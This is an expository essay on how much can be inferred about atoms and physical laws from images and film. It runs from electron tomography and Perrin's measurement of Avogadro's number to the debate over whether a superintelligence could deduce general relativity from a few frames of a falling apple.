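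The method, atomic electron tomography, works like a hospital CT scan. An electron microscope images a sample from many angles, and a computer combines the images into a three-dimensional map. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Deciphering chemical order/disorder and material properties at the single-atom level*, applied it to an iron and platinum particle about 8 nanometres across. They took 68 images while tilting the particle from about −66 to +64 degrees. Each image gave them some of the waves that add up to the particle's three-dimensional shape. Their algorithm then filled in the missing waves in 500 rounds, keeping the measured ones fixed and requiring the density to be zero outside the particle's boundary and never negative.

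The resulting map had thousands of bright peaks. Platinum scatters electrons more strongly than iron, so Yang and colleagues sorted the peaks by brightness into platinum atoms, iron atoms and false alarms. They then repeated the search with a different minimum distance between atoms. The two searches disagreed on a few peaks, which the team checked one by one against the original images. They ended up with 16,627 platinum atoms and 6,569 iron atoms, 23,196 in all.

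To test this result, the researchers simulated the 68 images that their finished model would produce and ran the whole procedure again on them. It identified 99.0% of the atoms correctly, leaving about 230 wrong, and placed the atoms within about 22 picometres of their positions in the model, about a twelfth of the distance between neighbouring atoms. This test assumes that the simulation represents the microscope correctly. A separate comparison of the measured positions with an ideal crystal lattice gave almost the same precision, which makes a large hidden error less likely.

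The different angles were essential, because a single view could mislead however long it was studied. When Yang and colleagues simulated views of the particle from single directions, some regions looked like small grains with a particular arrangement of iron and platinum. In the three-dimensional map, those regions contained no such grains, only two larger grains of another type, one behind the other.

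Later work improved the precision. *Direct observation of three-dimensional atomic structure of twinned metallic nanoparticles* (2021) reports locating the 3,504 atoms of a dumbbell-shaped platinum particle from only 21 images, with an estimated precision of 9.9 picometres and an error of 0.23% in identifying atoms. Part of the improvement came from a neural network that had learned from simulated particles what a map of atoms should look like. Such a network acts as a prior, so one trained on crystals might make a disordered particle look ordered. A network trained on disordered arrangements also improved the map, which suggests that the crystal order was really in the particle. *Advancing atomic electron tomography with neural networks* (2025) cites studies that have since extended the method to amorphous solids, whose atoms have no repeating pattern.

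These results don't conflict with the counting argument about the oak, because an object this small takes few bits to describe. Listing its 23,196 atoms with their types and their positions to 22 picometres takes at most about 600,000 bits, or about 1% of the bits in a video frame. The microscope succeeds because the electrons it records, unlike the light reaching a webcam, have been affected by individual atoms.

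Even so, tomography doesn't give a microstate. The atoms vibrate, and a series of images takes far longer than one vibration, so the map shows each atom's average position. *Revealing 3-dimensional core-shell interface structures at the single-atom level* (2022) accounts for this by blurring each atom in its models of palladium and platinum particles. The blur, roughly 24 to 33 picometres in each direction, also covers the width of the beam. An atom's displacement at a given instant can therefore be as large as the error in its average position, and the map doesn't include velocities.

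To track how an object changes over time, researchers have to pause the change, map the object, and then let the change resume. In *Capturing Nucleation at 4D Atomic Resolution* (2018), a team mapped iron-platinum particles, heated them again, found the same particles and mapped them a second time. Each map exposed the particles to about 800,000 electrons per square ångström (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The team took extra images before, during and after each mapping to check that the beam had not visibly rearranged the metal.

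Wood and sap wouldn't survive that treatment. The samples also have to sit in a vacuum and be thin enough for electrons to pass through, so mapping the oak this way would mean first freezing it and cutting it into specks. There would be about 4 × 10²⁴ specks the size of Yang and colleagues' particle, and mapping one every second would take ten million times the age of the universe. The microscopist would destroy the tree to learn something about its earlier state, like the experimenter who presses a button on Moore's box.

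### A portrait of no one in particular

Biologists work around radiation damage by combining pictures of many copies of a molecule, but this reveals the structure the copies share rather than the details of any single copy. Proteins lose their fine structure after a few tens of electrons per square ångström, tens of thousands of times fewer than the metal particles received. A picture taken with so few electrons is mostly noise. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze a thin film of water containing many copies of the same molecule, so quickly that the water becomes a glass instead of forming ice crystals. They photograph the copies, which lie at different angles, and a computer works out each angle and combines the pictures. Averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of pictures, so combining a hundred thousand reduces it about 300-fold.

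The result is the structure that the copies have in common. If a loop of the protein points left in half the copies and right in the other half, a simple average shows two faint loops, though each molecule has only one. Software can often sort the copies into left and right groups and produce a sharp structure for each. But these structures still describe kinds of molecule rather than individual ones, and regions where every copy is slightly different remain blurred.

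Averaging is the right way to learn how cellulose is generally arranged, because individual differences are a nuisance for that purpose. But it can't show where this oak's atoms are, because it removes the individual differences that we would need to know. Yang and colleagues stress that their method uses no averaging over copies and assumes no crystal order, which is why it could find single iron atoms at sites where platinum would fit the pattern.

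### Positions that nobody can know

Suppose engineers overcame these difficulties and built an instrument that could locate every atom in the living oak at one instant. Quantum mechanics allows the positions of many particles to be measured simultaneously. But Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Locating a carbon atom to within 10 picometres therefore leaves its velocity uncertain by at least 260 metres a second. If nothing held it in place, it could travel the distance to its nearest neighbour within a trillionth of a second. Locating every carbon atom to within 1 picometre would destroy the oak, because it would leave them moving as fast as carbon atoms in a gas at 10,000 kelvin.

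Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how many collisions it takes for such uncertainty to make it unclear which ball in a collection will be hit next. They started with the smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows and multiplied it at each collision, as Krylov and others had done for ordinary errors. The estimate is about 8 collisions for billiards, about 25 for bumper cars, and less than one for air and water.

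Albrecht and Phillips's estimate is crude because it treats water as a gas of hard balls. They also conclude that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, which is much broader than the oak example requires. But the estimate still matters for the earlier argument about chaos, which assumed that each molecule follows an exact path that a good enough record could trace. If the estimate is even roughly right, a classical path no longer usefully describes the sap after about one collision.

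In orthodox quantum mechanics, an atom's wave function ψ is its complete description, and before a measurement there is no further fact about exactly where the atom is. In Bohm's theory there is such a fact, because particles follow definite paths guided by the wave function. In *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí (1992) argue that this doesn't help an observer find out where the atoms are any more precisely.

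They begin with what knowledge requires. Whatever an observer knows about an atom must be recorded somewhere outside it, in a brain, a photograph or a computer, and the record must be correlated with the atom's position. Let X be the position and Y the exact arrangement of every other particle in the universe, including all records. From Bohm's equations, and the assumption that the universe's starting arrangement was a typical one, they derive

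P(X is near x | Y) = |ψ(x)|² per unit volume,

where ψ is the atom's own wave function given its surroundings. The right-hand side is just the ordinary quantum probability. So once ψ is fixed, even a complete list of where everything else is adds nothing about where the atom is.

In Bohm's theory, an atom in a closed box is in one half, say the left, even when its wave function is spread equally over both halves. Nothing outside the box carries any trace of which half the atom is in. An observer can open the box and find the atom on the left, but the measurement confines the wave function to the left half, so the observer again knows exactly as much as |ψ|² allows. A tightly confined wave function also spreads out quickly, so the new knowledge is short-lived. Dürr and colleagues compare an instrument that could reveal more than |ψ|² allows to a perpetual motion machine.

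The limit applies to what observers can know about the present. As with the doubling numbers, they can know more about the past. If they prepare an atom with a known, spread-out wave function and then measure its position, they know both its wave function and its position at a past moment.

The derivation depends on what counts as "typical." Dürr and colleagues measure typicality by the quantum probabilities for the universe as a whole, which work as a prior over starting arrangements. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that the universe began in a different distribution, and that if any matter still retained it, experimenters could use that matter to beat the uncertainty principle. No one has found any. A simplicity prior also differs from the quantum one. If a short program could generate the starting arrangement of a Bohmian universe, an ideal Bayesian with a simplicity prior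 could in principle calculate where the atom in the box was, as in Schmidhuber's world. The advantage would come entirely from starting with the right prior, since no instrument would have measured the atom's position and no record outside the box would have been correlated with it under the quantum prior.

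## Which facts about atoms can be read from visible motion?

An ordinary microscope with a camera is enough to work out how many atoms are in a gram of carbon, even though no instrument can follow every atom in an oak. The camera has to film something small enough for molecules to push about, such as a plastic bead a thousandth of a millimetre across, floating in a drop of water. The bead moves constantly in an irregular jitter called Brownian motion, after the botanist Robert Brown, who described it in 1828. The bead is about three thousand times as wide as a water molecule, so the film shows the bead but not the molecules.

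Einstein (1905), in *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest*, calculated how far a tiny bead in a liquid should wander if moving molecules are responsible. His formula contains Avogadro's number N, the number of molecules or atoms in a mole (for example, 18 grams of water or 12 grams of carbon). Einstein wasn't sure that he was describing the motion Brown had seen, because the data he had were too imprecise. But he wrote that a failed prediction would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat.

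### From a jitter to a count

Consider only the bead's movement to the left and right. Divide the time into short intervals of length τ, each just long enough that the bead's shift in one interval gives no clue to its shift in the next. After n intervals the bead has moved a total distance x = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ. Squaring this sum gives n squares, such as Δ₁², and many cross products, such as Δ₁Δ₂. The cross products average out to zero, because the shifts are independent and go left as often as right. So the average of x² is n times the average of Δ². If t = nτ is the total time and D stands for the average of Δ² divided by 2τ, then

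⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt,

where the angle brackets mean an average. D is the diffusion coefficient. The typical distance grows with the square root of the time, so a bead takes four seconds to get twice as far as it gets in one. Einstein obtained the same result from a differential equation, whose solution also shows that the displacements follow a bell curve.

To connect D with N, Einstein imagined a steady force K pushing every bead in the same direction. The beads crowd together on one side until as many diffuse back as the force drives forward. He argued that a suspended bead differs from a dissolved molecule only in size, so ν beads per unit volume should exert the same osmotic pressure as ν dissolved molecules, which is RTν/N (R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature). At equilibrium, the difference in pressure from place to place balances the force:

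Kν = (RT/N) dν/dx.

The flow of beads gives a second equation. By Stokes's law, a force K drags a sphere of radius a through a liquid of viscosity η at a speed of K/(6πηa). The force therefore carries νK/(6πηa) beads across each unit of area per second, while diffusion carries D dν/dx back:

νK/(6πηa) = D dν/dx.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the force and the crowding, and leaves

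D = RT/(6πηaN).

The larger N is, the less the bead jitters. If water were a continuous fluid, N would in effect be infinite and the bead would stay still.

For a bead of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 20 °C, with a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds, the diffusion coefficient D is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. The typical shift in one second, √(2D), is about 0.9 micrometres, which is nearly the width of the bead and large enough to see with any decent microscope.

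An observer who doesn't know N can run the calculation backwards:

N = RTt/(3πηa⟨x²⟩).

Suppose the film gives an average squared shift of 0.86 square micrometres after one second. With RT equal to 2,437 joules per mole and 3πηa equal to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, N is about 6.0 × 10²³. Dividing N by 12 gives the number of atoms in a gram of carbon, about 5 × 10²².

### What the film leaves out

The film gives only D. To get N, the observer also needs the temperature, the viscosity of the water, the radius of the bead and the width of a pixel in micrometres. As with the mass and stiffness of the block on the spring, different combinations of these quantities fit the same film. If the water were twice as viscous as the observer assumed, the observer would report twice the true N.

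Einstein predicted that a similar bead at 17 °C would shift 0.8 micrometres in one second, but he used a viscosity about a quarter higher than the value in modern tables. Someone who filmed real beads at that temperature and trusted his viscosity would have found an N about a fifth too low, no matter how long they filmed. An error in the pixel width matters even more, because ⟨x²⟩ depends on the square of that width, and the bead's radius also depends on it if the observer measures the radius on the screen. In that case, overestimating the pixel width by 2% makes N about 6% too low.

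Chance also adds a relative error of about √(2/n) to the average of n independent squared shifts, or 10% for 200 shifts and 1% for 20,000. At one shift a second, recording 20,000 shifts takes five and a half hours with one bead, or 17 minutes with twenty beads filmed at once.

Errors in locating the bead are easier to deal with. If each measured position is off by a random 0.1 micrometres, the errors add 0.02 square micrometres to the mean squared shift, ⟨x²⟩, whether the two frames are one second apart or ten. The contribution from the bead's actual motion grows with time, so the observer can plot ⟨x²⟩ against the interval and use only the slope.

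A film of the bead can be used to calculate the number of molecules in a mole, but not to measure the bead's velocity. The theory gives a bead of this size a typical speed of nearly 3 millimetres a second along any one direction. The water's drag makes it lose that velocity within about a twenty-millionth of a second, and new impacts then send it in another direction. Between frames a sixtieth of a second apart, the bead typically ends up only 0.12 micrometres from where it started, so its speed appears about 400 times too low. Einstein showed in 1907 that nobody could observe these velocities directly, according to *Brownian Motion* in the Einstein Papers.

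### Perrin's grains

The French physicist Jean Perrin began with a different method, which needs no record of movement at all. Grains in still water thin out with height, just as air does above the ground, because gravity pulls them down while their jitter spreads them upward. If m is a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, the number of grains at height h is proportional to

e^(−Nmgh/RT).

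Perrin used grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, with a radius of 0.212 micrometres. He counted about 13,000 of them at four levels 30 micrometres apart and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. The grains were about a fifth denser than water. Putting these figures into the formula gives an N of about 7 × 10²³. Perrin (1909) settled on 7.05 × 10²³ in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*.

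Perrin and his students then tested Einstein's formula by marking the positions of single grains at regular intervals. Victor Henri had filmed Brownian motion in 1908, but the displacements he measured did not fit the formula. Those that Perrin's doctoral student Chaudesaigues measured the same year agreed with it very well, as the Einstein Papers note. This method gave an N of 7.15 × 10²³. Perrin also measured rotation, using much larger grains with visible flaws inside, which turned by about 14 degrees a minute. To Einstein's surprise, this worked too, and gave an N of 6.5 × 10²³.

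The accepted value of Avogadro's number is now 6.02 × 10²³, so Perrin's first two results were 17% and 19% too high. Both depended on the radius of the grains, and underestimating it would raise both, so their close agreement was weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed. Critics at the time focused on Stokes's law, which physicists had tested only on much larger spheres, and Perrin separately checked that it held for his grains.

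A century later, *Einstein, Perrin, and the reality of atoms* (2006) reported repeating the displacement experiment with a digital camera on the microscope, which made the work far less tedious. A camera also makes it easy to collect many more displacements. This reduces random error but not errors from a wrong particle radius or a badly calibrated scale.

### Does agreement prove that atoms exist?

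Perrin later compiled a list of methods for finding N. Coko (2019), in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, counts thirteen methods and calls the list the best-known part of Perrin's case for atoms. Some used the blue of the sky or the helium given off by radium instead of grains in water. The values of N ranged from about 6 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³.

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, used this kind of agreement to argue for believing in unobservable things. His second method was electrolysis. Depositing a mole of silver from a silver salt solution takes 96,487 coulombs of charge. Dividing that by the charge of one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives Avogadro's number again. Salmon argued that without atoms, this agreement would be as miraculous as finding that California's grapes matched Brazil's coffee beans in number every year. He proposed a common cause, like the one Reichenbach's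 Copernicus inferred from the shadows, except that here the cause is a lasting structure of matter instead of a single event.

Suppose that without atoms, each of the thirteen methods could have given a value anywhere in a thousandfold range, with equal probability on a logarithmic scale. The chance that all thirteen would fall within 25% of one another is then about 2 in 10¹⁷. This exaggerates the case, because several of the methods share assumptions, but even a much weaker version of the argument rules out coincidence. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* calls the appeal to improbable coincidence a "blunt rationale" and criticizes philosophers who praise Perrin's argument for rarely going beyond it.

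As with the cube, coincidence is easier to rule out than a theory that keeps every observable consequence of atomic theory but leaves out the atoms. Perrin showed how to construct such a theory. If two methods give N as functions of different measurable quantities, we can set the functions equal. This eliminates N and leaves a law that links, say, Brownian motion to the decay of radium, with no reference to anything invisible. No measurement of these quantities can favour atoms over the full set of such laws. But thirteen methods require twelve separate laws, all of which follow from the single assumption that matter comes in countable pieces. A simplicity prior therefore favours atoms, and the remaining disagreement is about whether simplicity is a reason for belief.

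Bas van Fraassen has a different account of what Perrin achieved. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) argues that scientists must be able to determine each important quantity in a good empirical theory by measurement, and that different ways of doing so must give the same value. The measurements can rely on the theory itself. For most of the nineteenth century, the theory of molecules did badly by this standard. Chemists knew the ratios of molecular masses but could not work out the masses themselves from these. Some values also failed to agree. If the molecules of a gas are smooth hard spheres, its specific heat at constant pressure should be 5/3 of its specific heat at constant volume, but experiments gave a ratio of 1.4. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell concluded that this discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis.

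Van Fraassen argues that Perrin finished tying the theory's quantities to measurements, and that interpreting this as proof that molecules exist is optional. He points out that Perrin's calculations treated molecules as hard elastic spheres, a picture already known to be inadequate. They also assumed that a visible grain behaves like one very large molecule, which Perrin admitted "cannot be averred without hesitation."

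Van Fraassen is right that the measurement depends on the theory. Einstein's derivation gets N only by assuming that beads and molecules obey the same law of osmotic pressure, and someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to treat the film as a count of anything. But the assumption didn't guarantee that the answers would agree, as the specific heats show. Van Fraassen accepts this and counts the agreement as a real empirical success.

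The philosopher Penelope Maddy, whom van Fraassen criticizes, holds that scientists already found the atomic theory useful before Einstein and Perrin, and that the new evidence gave them good reason to believe it. Van Fraassen replies that this is poor history, because the theory was in serious trouble in the preceding decades. A reply based on Nancy Cartwright's reading of Perrin seems stronger. According to Mayo (1986), Cartwright takes Perrin to have inferred the most probable cause of what he saw, but not the truth of any particular theory about that cause. It then matters much less that the hard-sphere picture is false, since Perrin could be wrong about what molecules are like and still count them roughly correctly. Chen and Hricko similarly conclude that Perrin's work justified only the minimal belief that atoms and molecules exist as discrete particles too small to observe.

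That minimal belief still needs a prior. Peter Achinstein's reconstruction of Perrin's reasoning starts by giving the atomic hypothesis a probability of at least one half, which surprises van Fraassen. It seems a fair starting point for a physicist in 1908, who had a century of evidence from chemistry. A strict empiricist can still decline to believe in atoms, and will make the same predictions about every grain as someone who does believe in them.

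### Steel and aluminium on film

Cameras can pick up many tiny movements besides Brownian motion. In *The Visual Microphone* (2014), Abe Davis and colleagues recovered speech from a silent high-speed film of a crisp packet, shot through soundproof glass. Sound made the packet tremble, often by less than a hundredth of a pixel. When an edge between light and dark moves by a hundredth of a pixel, the pixels along it change brightness by about a hundredth of the difference between the two sides. Noise can hide this change in a single pixel, but averaging over ten thousand pixels reduces the noise a hundredfold.

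This works because all the pixels move to the same sound. It would not help with ten thousand atoms that each moved independently. The signal recovered from the film also has an arbitrary scale, because a loud voice can produce the same trembling in a stiff packet as a quiet voice produces in a floppy one. To find the true loudness, a listener has to know how the packet responds to sound, perhaps by first playing it a sound of known volume.

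A follow-up, *Visual Vibrometry* (2015), used small vibrations to estimate the properties of materials, including metal rods clamped at one end. The frequency at which such a rod vibrates is proportional to

(d/L²) × √(E/ρ),

where d is its diameter, L its length, E the stiffness of the metal and ρ its density. An observer who can measure the rod's dimensions on the film still gets only the ratio of stiffness to density. This causes real trouble with two very common metals. Steel is about three times as stiff as aluminium and about three times as dense, so steel and aluminium rods of the same size vibrate at almost the same frequency. Copper has about half that ratio, so a copper rod gives itself away by vibrating about 30% more slowly.

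We can also learn something about atoms from the ratio E/ρ. In the simplest model of a solid, atoms of mass m sit a distance b apart in a cubic grid, joined to their neighbours by springs of stiffness k. The solid's stiffness E is then k/b and its density ρ is m/b³, so E/ρ equals kb²/m. If the observer knows the spacing from some other source, a film of the rod gives only the ratio k/m for its atoms, as the earlier film did for the block on its spring. Weighing the rod gives its density, and therefore the stiffness of the metal. To find the mass of one atom, the observer also needs the spacing or Avogadro's number.

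### Seventeen billion collisions between frames

In 1998 the physicist Pierre Gaspard and colleagues looked for evidence in a Brownian path that the motion of the molecules is chaotic. Their data gave the position, every sixtieth of a second, of a particle 2.5 micrometres across in water, according to *Deterministic Brownian Motion*. *Chaos or Noise* puts the whole record at about 150,000 positions, or some 40 minutes of film.

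Gaspard and colleagues looked for stretches where the particle nearly retraced an earlier part of its path. In a simple, regular system, two stretches that match for a while usually keep matching. In a chaotic system they soon diverge, so matches become exponentially rarer as the stretches get longer. The rate of this decline gives an estimate of the entropy rate, which is positive in a chaotic system. The team found a positive lower bound on the entropy rate and concluded that the molecules' motion was chaotic.

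Dettmann, Cohen and van Beijeren (1999), in *Microscopic chaos from Brownian motion?*, answered with a counterexample. They simulated a point particle moving among fixed square obstacles, scattered at random over half of a plane. Neighbouring paths that bounce off the same flat side do not fan out as they would from a round obstacle. A corner can separate them, but the gap never grows exponentially, as it would in a chaotic system. The simulated path still looked strikingly like the real particle's. The same analysis, applied to a million points along it, produced nearly identical graphs and an apparently positive entropy rate. The path's disorder came from the random arrangement of the squares.

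Grassberger and Schreiber make the same objection with an even simpler case in *Does macroscopic disorder imply microscopic chaos?*. Brownian motion also arises when a particle moves through an ideal gas whose molecules never interact with one another, a system physicists would not usually call chaotic. *Chaos or Noise* adds that truly random kicks would also fit the data, so the record doesn't even show that the motion is deterministic.

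Most physicists think the molecules in water move chaotically, and *Viscosity and Microscopic Chaos* still describes chaos in the fluid as the apparent origin of the particle's erratic path. The dispute was only about whether the film was evidence of that chaos. Dettmann and colleagues point out that each molecule in a liquid collides about every 10⁻¹² seconds, or some 17 billion times between frames. They think a decisive test would need measurements about 10⁻¹² seconds apart or less. A later paper, *Microscopic chaos and diffusion*, found a method that distinguishes round obstacles from square ones in simulations. So a fast enough camera could in principle distinguish the two models, though the one used for the film was far too slow.

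### Why the count survives

Gaspard's film failed to reveal chaos for much the same reason that Perrin's grains revealed N. By the central limit theorem, the sum of a very large number of small, independent kicks follows a bell curve whose width depends only on their average square. Round obstacles, square obstacles and random noise can therefore all produce the same curve. But in water at a known temperature, Einstein's formula ties the width to N, so Perrin could infer N even though other details of the kicks were lost.

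If a camera locates the bead to within 10 nanometres, the bead's shift between two frames carries about six bits of information in each direction. Those six bits reflect the combined pushes of billions of molecules. By the next frame the molecules have rearranged, so the observer can't combine the bits from successive frames to work out where any molecule was. But N is the same in every frame, so information about it accumulates. Narrowing N down from a factor of a thousand to 1% takes only about seven bits, which 20,000 shifts supply, though inefficiently. If the drop dries out before the observer has finished, a fresh drop with different molecules works just as well.

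## Could the laws of physics be inferred from a few frames of a falling apple?

The laws of physics are the same in every frame of a film. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. Newton's mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis, he says, but general relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He thinks the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

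The claim comes after a story in which the stars flicker in a code aimed at Earth. The flickers encode a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and another grid follows every ten years. A civilisation full of Einsteins works out that the grids are pictures of moving objects. The third picture forces a major revision of their physics because it shows how the motion changes, and from the fifth onward the pictures look almost exactly as expected. To avoid fooling themselves, they show some students only the first 32 rows of a grid and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently.

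### Thought of, probable or confirmed

If "under consideration" only means that the theory has been thought of, the claim is true, but not because of the apple. An ideal Bayesian with a simplicity prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before it sees any frames. A more limited reasoner could think of the theory by doing mathematics, since, as Yudkowsky points out, Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

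The best-known reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. Titotal argues that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations of gravity without having deduced them, and so interprets Yudkowsky's claim as one about probability. On this reading, Newton's law of gravity would rank near the top of the list of hypotheses after three frames of the apple, and general relativity would be fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, though his phrase "direct consideration" does suggest something better than a place on an infinite list.

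Confirming relativity would require even more, because the frames would have to favour it over Newton's theory. Yudkowsky doesn't claim they could, but this is the easiest reading to check, and checking it shows what the other two readings depend on.

### Three points and a parabola

Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and the first catches the apple just as it starts to fall. In the next two frames it has fallen 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres, or 1 and 4 if we take the first distance as the unit. If the acceleration is constant, the apple will be at 9 in the fourth frame. But the steps between frames, 1 and 3, also fit a law by which each step is three times as long as the last, which would put the apple at 13.

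Any three positions at equal time intervals fit some constant acceleration, so it takes a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Motion blur might allow an earlier test, because the length of the smear in each frame gives a rough speed. A simplicity prior may already favour constant acceleration after three frames, but the positions haven't yet tested it.

The film also gives the acceleration only in pixels. An apple 8 centimetres wide, 2 metres away and accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared looks exactly like one 16 centimetres wide, 4 metres away and accelerating at 19.6. The observer can measure the acceleration in apple-widths, at about 1.2 per frame per frame. To convert that to metres per second squared, they need the size of the apple and the time between frames.

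Suppose the viewers know the film's length scale and frame rate, so they can calculate that the apple's acceleration g is 9.8 m/s². In Newton's theory, g = GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. A planet with twice the Earth's radius and four times its mass would produce the same film.

With a sharp enough camera, an observer could tell these two planets apart, because gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the ground. After falling a height h, the apple is ahead of a uniformly accelerating one by about h²/(3R), where R is the planet's radius. For a one-metre fall on Earth, this is 52 nanometres. In a webcam video of such a fall, each pixel covers about a millimetre, roughly 20,000 times as much. An observer who managed to measure R this way could calculate the product GM, but would need another experiment to find the planet's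 mass.

The apple may not be falling towards a planet at all, since, as titotal points out, it would seem to fall in the same way if the camera were on a spaceship accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared. This ambiguity is a problem for anyone hoping to deduce Newton's law, but Einstein began with it. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable from the inside. So the film contains a hint of relativity for a reasoner willing to treat the ambiguity as a law of nature. Newton's theory fits the same film by treating the mass that gravity pulls on as equal to the mass that resists acceleration.

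The two theories do predict slightly different falls. At the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton are of relative order

GM/(Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where c is the speed of light. Over a one-metre fall that is about 0.7 nanometres, or the width of a few atoms. Even this overstates what a perfect camera could use, because the observer doesn't know g in advance and could explain most of the difference by making g very slightly larger. The part that no choice of g can imitate is of relative order gh/c², or about 10⁻¹⁶. For a one-metre fall, that is a distance smaller than a proton. No webcam film of a falling apple could confirm relativity over Newton.

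The blade of grass doesn't reveal the strength of gravity either. A blade of length L, thickness d, density ρ and stiffness E, growing out sideways, sags by a fraction of its length proportional to ρgL³/(Ed²), so doubling both gravity and stiffness leaves the picture unchanged. The observer knows neither the density nor the stiffness, and titotal says that grass stays upright because of internal structures that a webcam can't capture.

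### Two apples and a breeze

According to titotal, the laws of physics came from experiments that isolated one variable at a time, which a webcam video of an apple doesn't do. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a gravitational force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates towards the other at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (The essay gives 2 × 10⁻¹², more than ten times too low, apparently because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) In the fifth of a second that three frames span, each apple moves half a picometre, hundreds of times less than the width of an atom.

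A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Filming more apples wouldn't necessarily average this out, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which may draw them together. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but titotal writes that this kind of experiment "cannot be conducted by accident." Cavendish used balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

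Newton's law predicts that two apples falling side by side won't visibly approach each other. Titotal's further claim, that this observation counts against the law for someone who has never heard of the Earth, is therefore not quite right. But the law explains nothing on the screen unless there is also a huge mass off the screen, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apples, and Titotal thinks Ockham's razor counts against such a theory.

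But a simplicity prior need not penalize a large number heavily. Stating that the hidden mass is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple takes perhaps a dozen bits. The idea that the world extends beyond the edge of the picture isn't strange either. Yet an even shorter rule, "everything accelerates downward at the same rate", fits the film just as well as Newton's law, without a planet, a mass or a force that varies with distance. The film gives no evidence that the force varies with distance. If it does vary, there is a good geometrical reason to prefer an inverse-square force to an inverse-cube one, because an influence spreading out from a point in three dimensions weakens with the square of the distance.

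The essay also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by code that includes neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity. So nobody could have found those laws in the pictures. The example shows that a picture can look right without the right physics behind it. It is weaker as an argument about webcams, because a real frame contains photon noise and lens distortions that an ordinary rendering leaves out, and an ideal reasoner would notice the difference. But a more careful programmer could add the noise and distortions, and the reasoner would then have to rely on its prior again.

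### What the light adds

The apple's path is only a small part of the information in the frames. In the discussion that followed the essay, defenders of Yudkowsky's claim looked for evidence in the rest. Shading shows where the light comes from. If the apple turns between frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side as others appear on the other. For this reason, titotal agrees that two frames could be enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. Coloured fringes show that the lens bends some colours more than others. A reasoner who got from there to the laws of electromagnetism would be much closer to relativity, since Einstein's 1905 theory grew out of those laws.

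Recovering the spectrum of light from a webcam image is hard. A spectrum divided into thirty bands has thirty brightnesses, but the camera records only three weighted sums of them, which leaves twenty-seven dimensions undetermined. An observer who already suspected that the light came from a hot, glowing body would have far fewer possibilities to consider, because temperature alone fixes the shape of such a spectrum. But titotal objects that someone who has seen only a couple of images doesn't know what temperature is.

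The defenders have a better argument from the quantity of data. One guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte of computer code, and Hutter roughly estimates that all the known laws, in their shortest form, would take perhaps 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits. Three high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits. According to Yudkowsky, one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. By that standard, three frames have thousands of times the capacity needed to pick out the laws, whereas the watcher who wanted to locate the oak's atoms had far too few bits.

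An image can have a high capacity and still contain little information. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on takes a picture no more informative than one from an old Game Boy camera. A pixel helps to choose between two laws only if they assign different probabilities to its value, and Newton's and Einstein's laws assign practically the same probabilities to every pixel of the apple.

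### From laws to pixels

A short program for the laws of physics can't predict any pixels on its own. It also needs a description of a planet with apples on it, a camera, the camera's position, and how the camera's chip turns light into numbers in a file. One commenter called these additions "bridge rules" and argued that they take far more bits than the laws. Another guessed that they would fit in a megabyte. At eight million bits, they would be 500 times as long as Hutter's laws but much shorter than three frames of video.

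The bridge matters because shallower hypotheses can do without most of it. A basic ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following rays of light, takes about 35 lines of code. Its scene could contain a red ball, a green plane, a blue background and a lamp, with the ball dropping by 1 unit, then 3, then 5. This toy world has no atoms, planet or field equations, but it directly produces something close to the right pixels. The speckles on the apple's skin would have to be listed separately, but a program based on the true laws would also need extra information to specify this particular apple's speckles.

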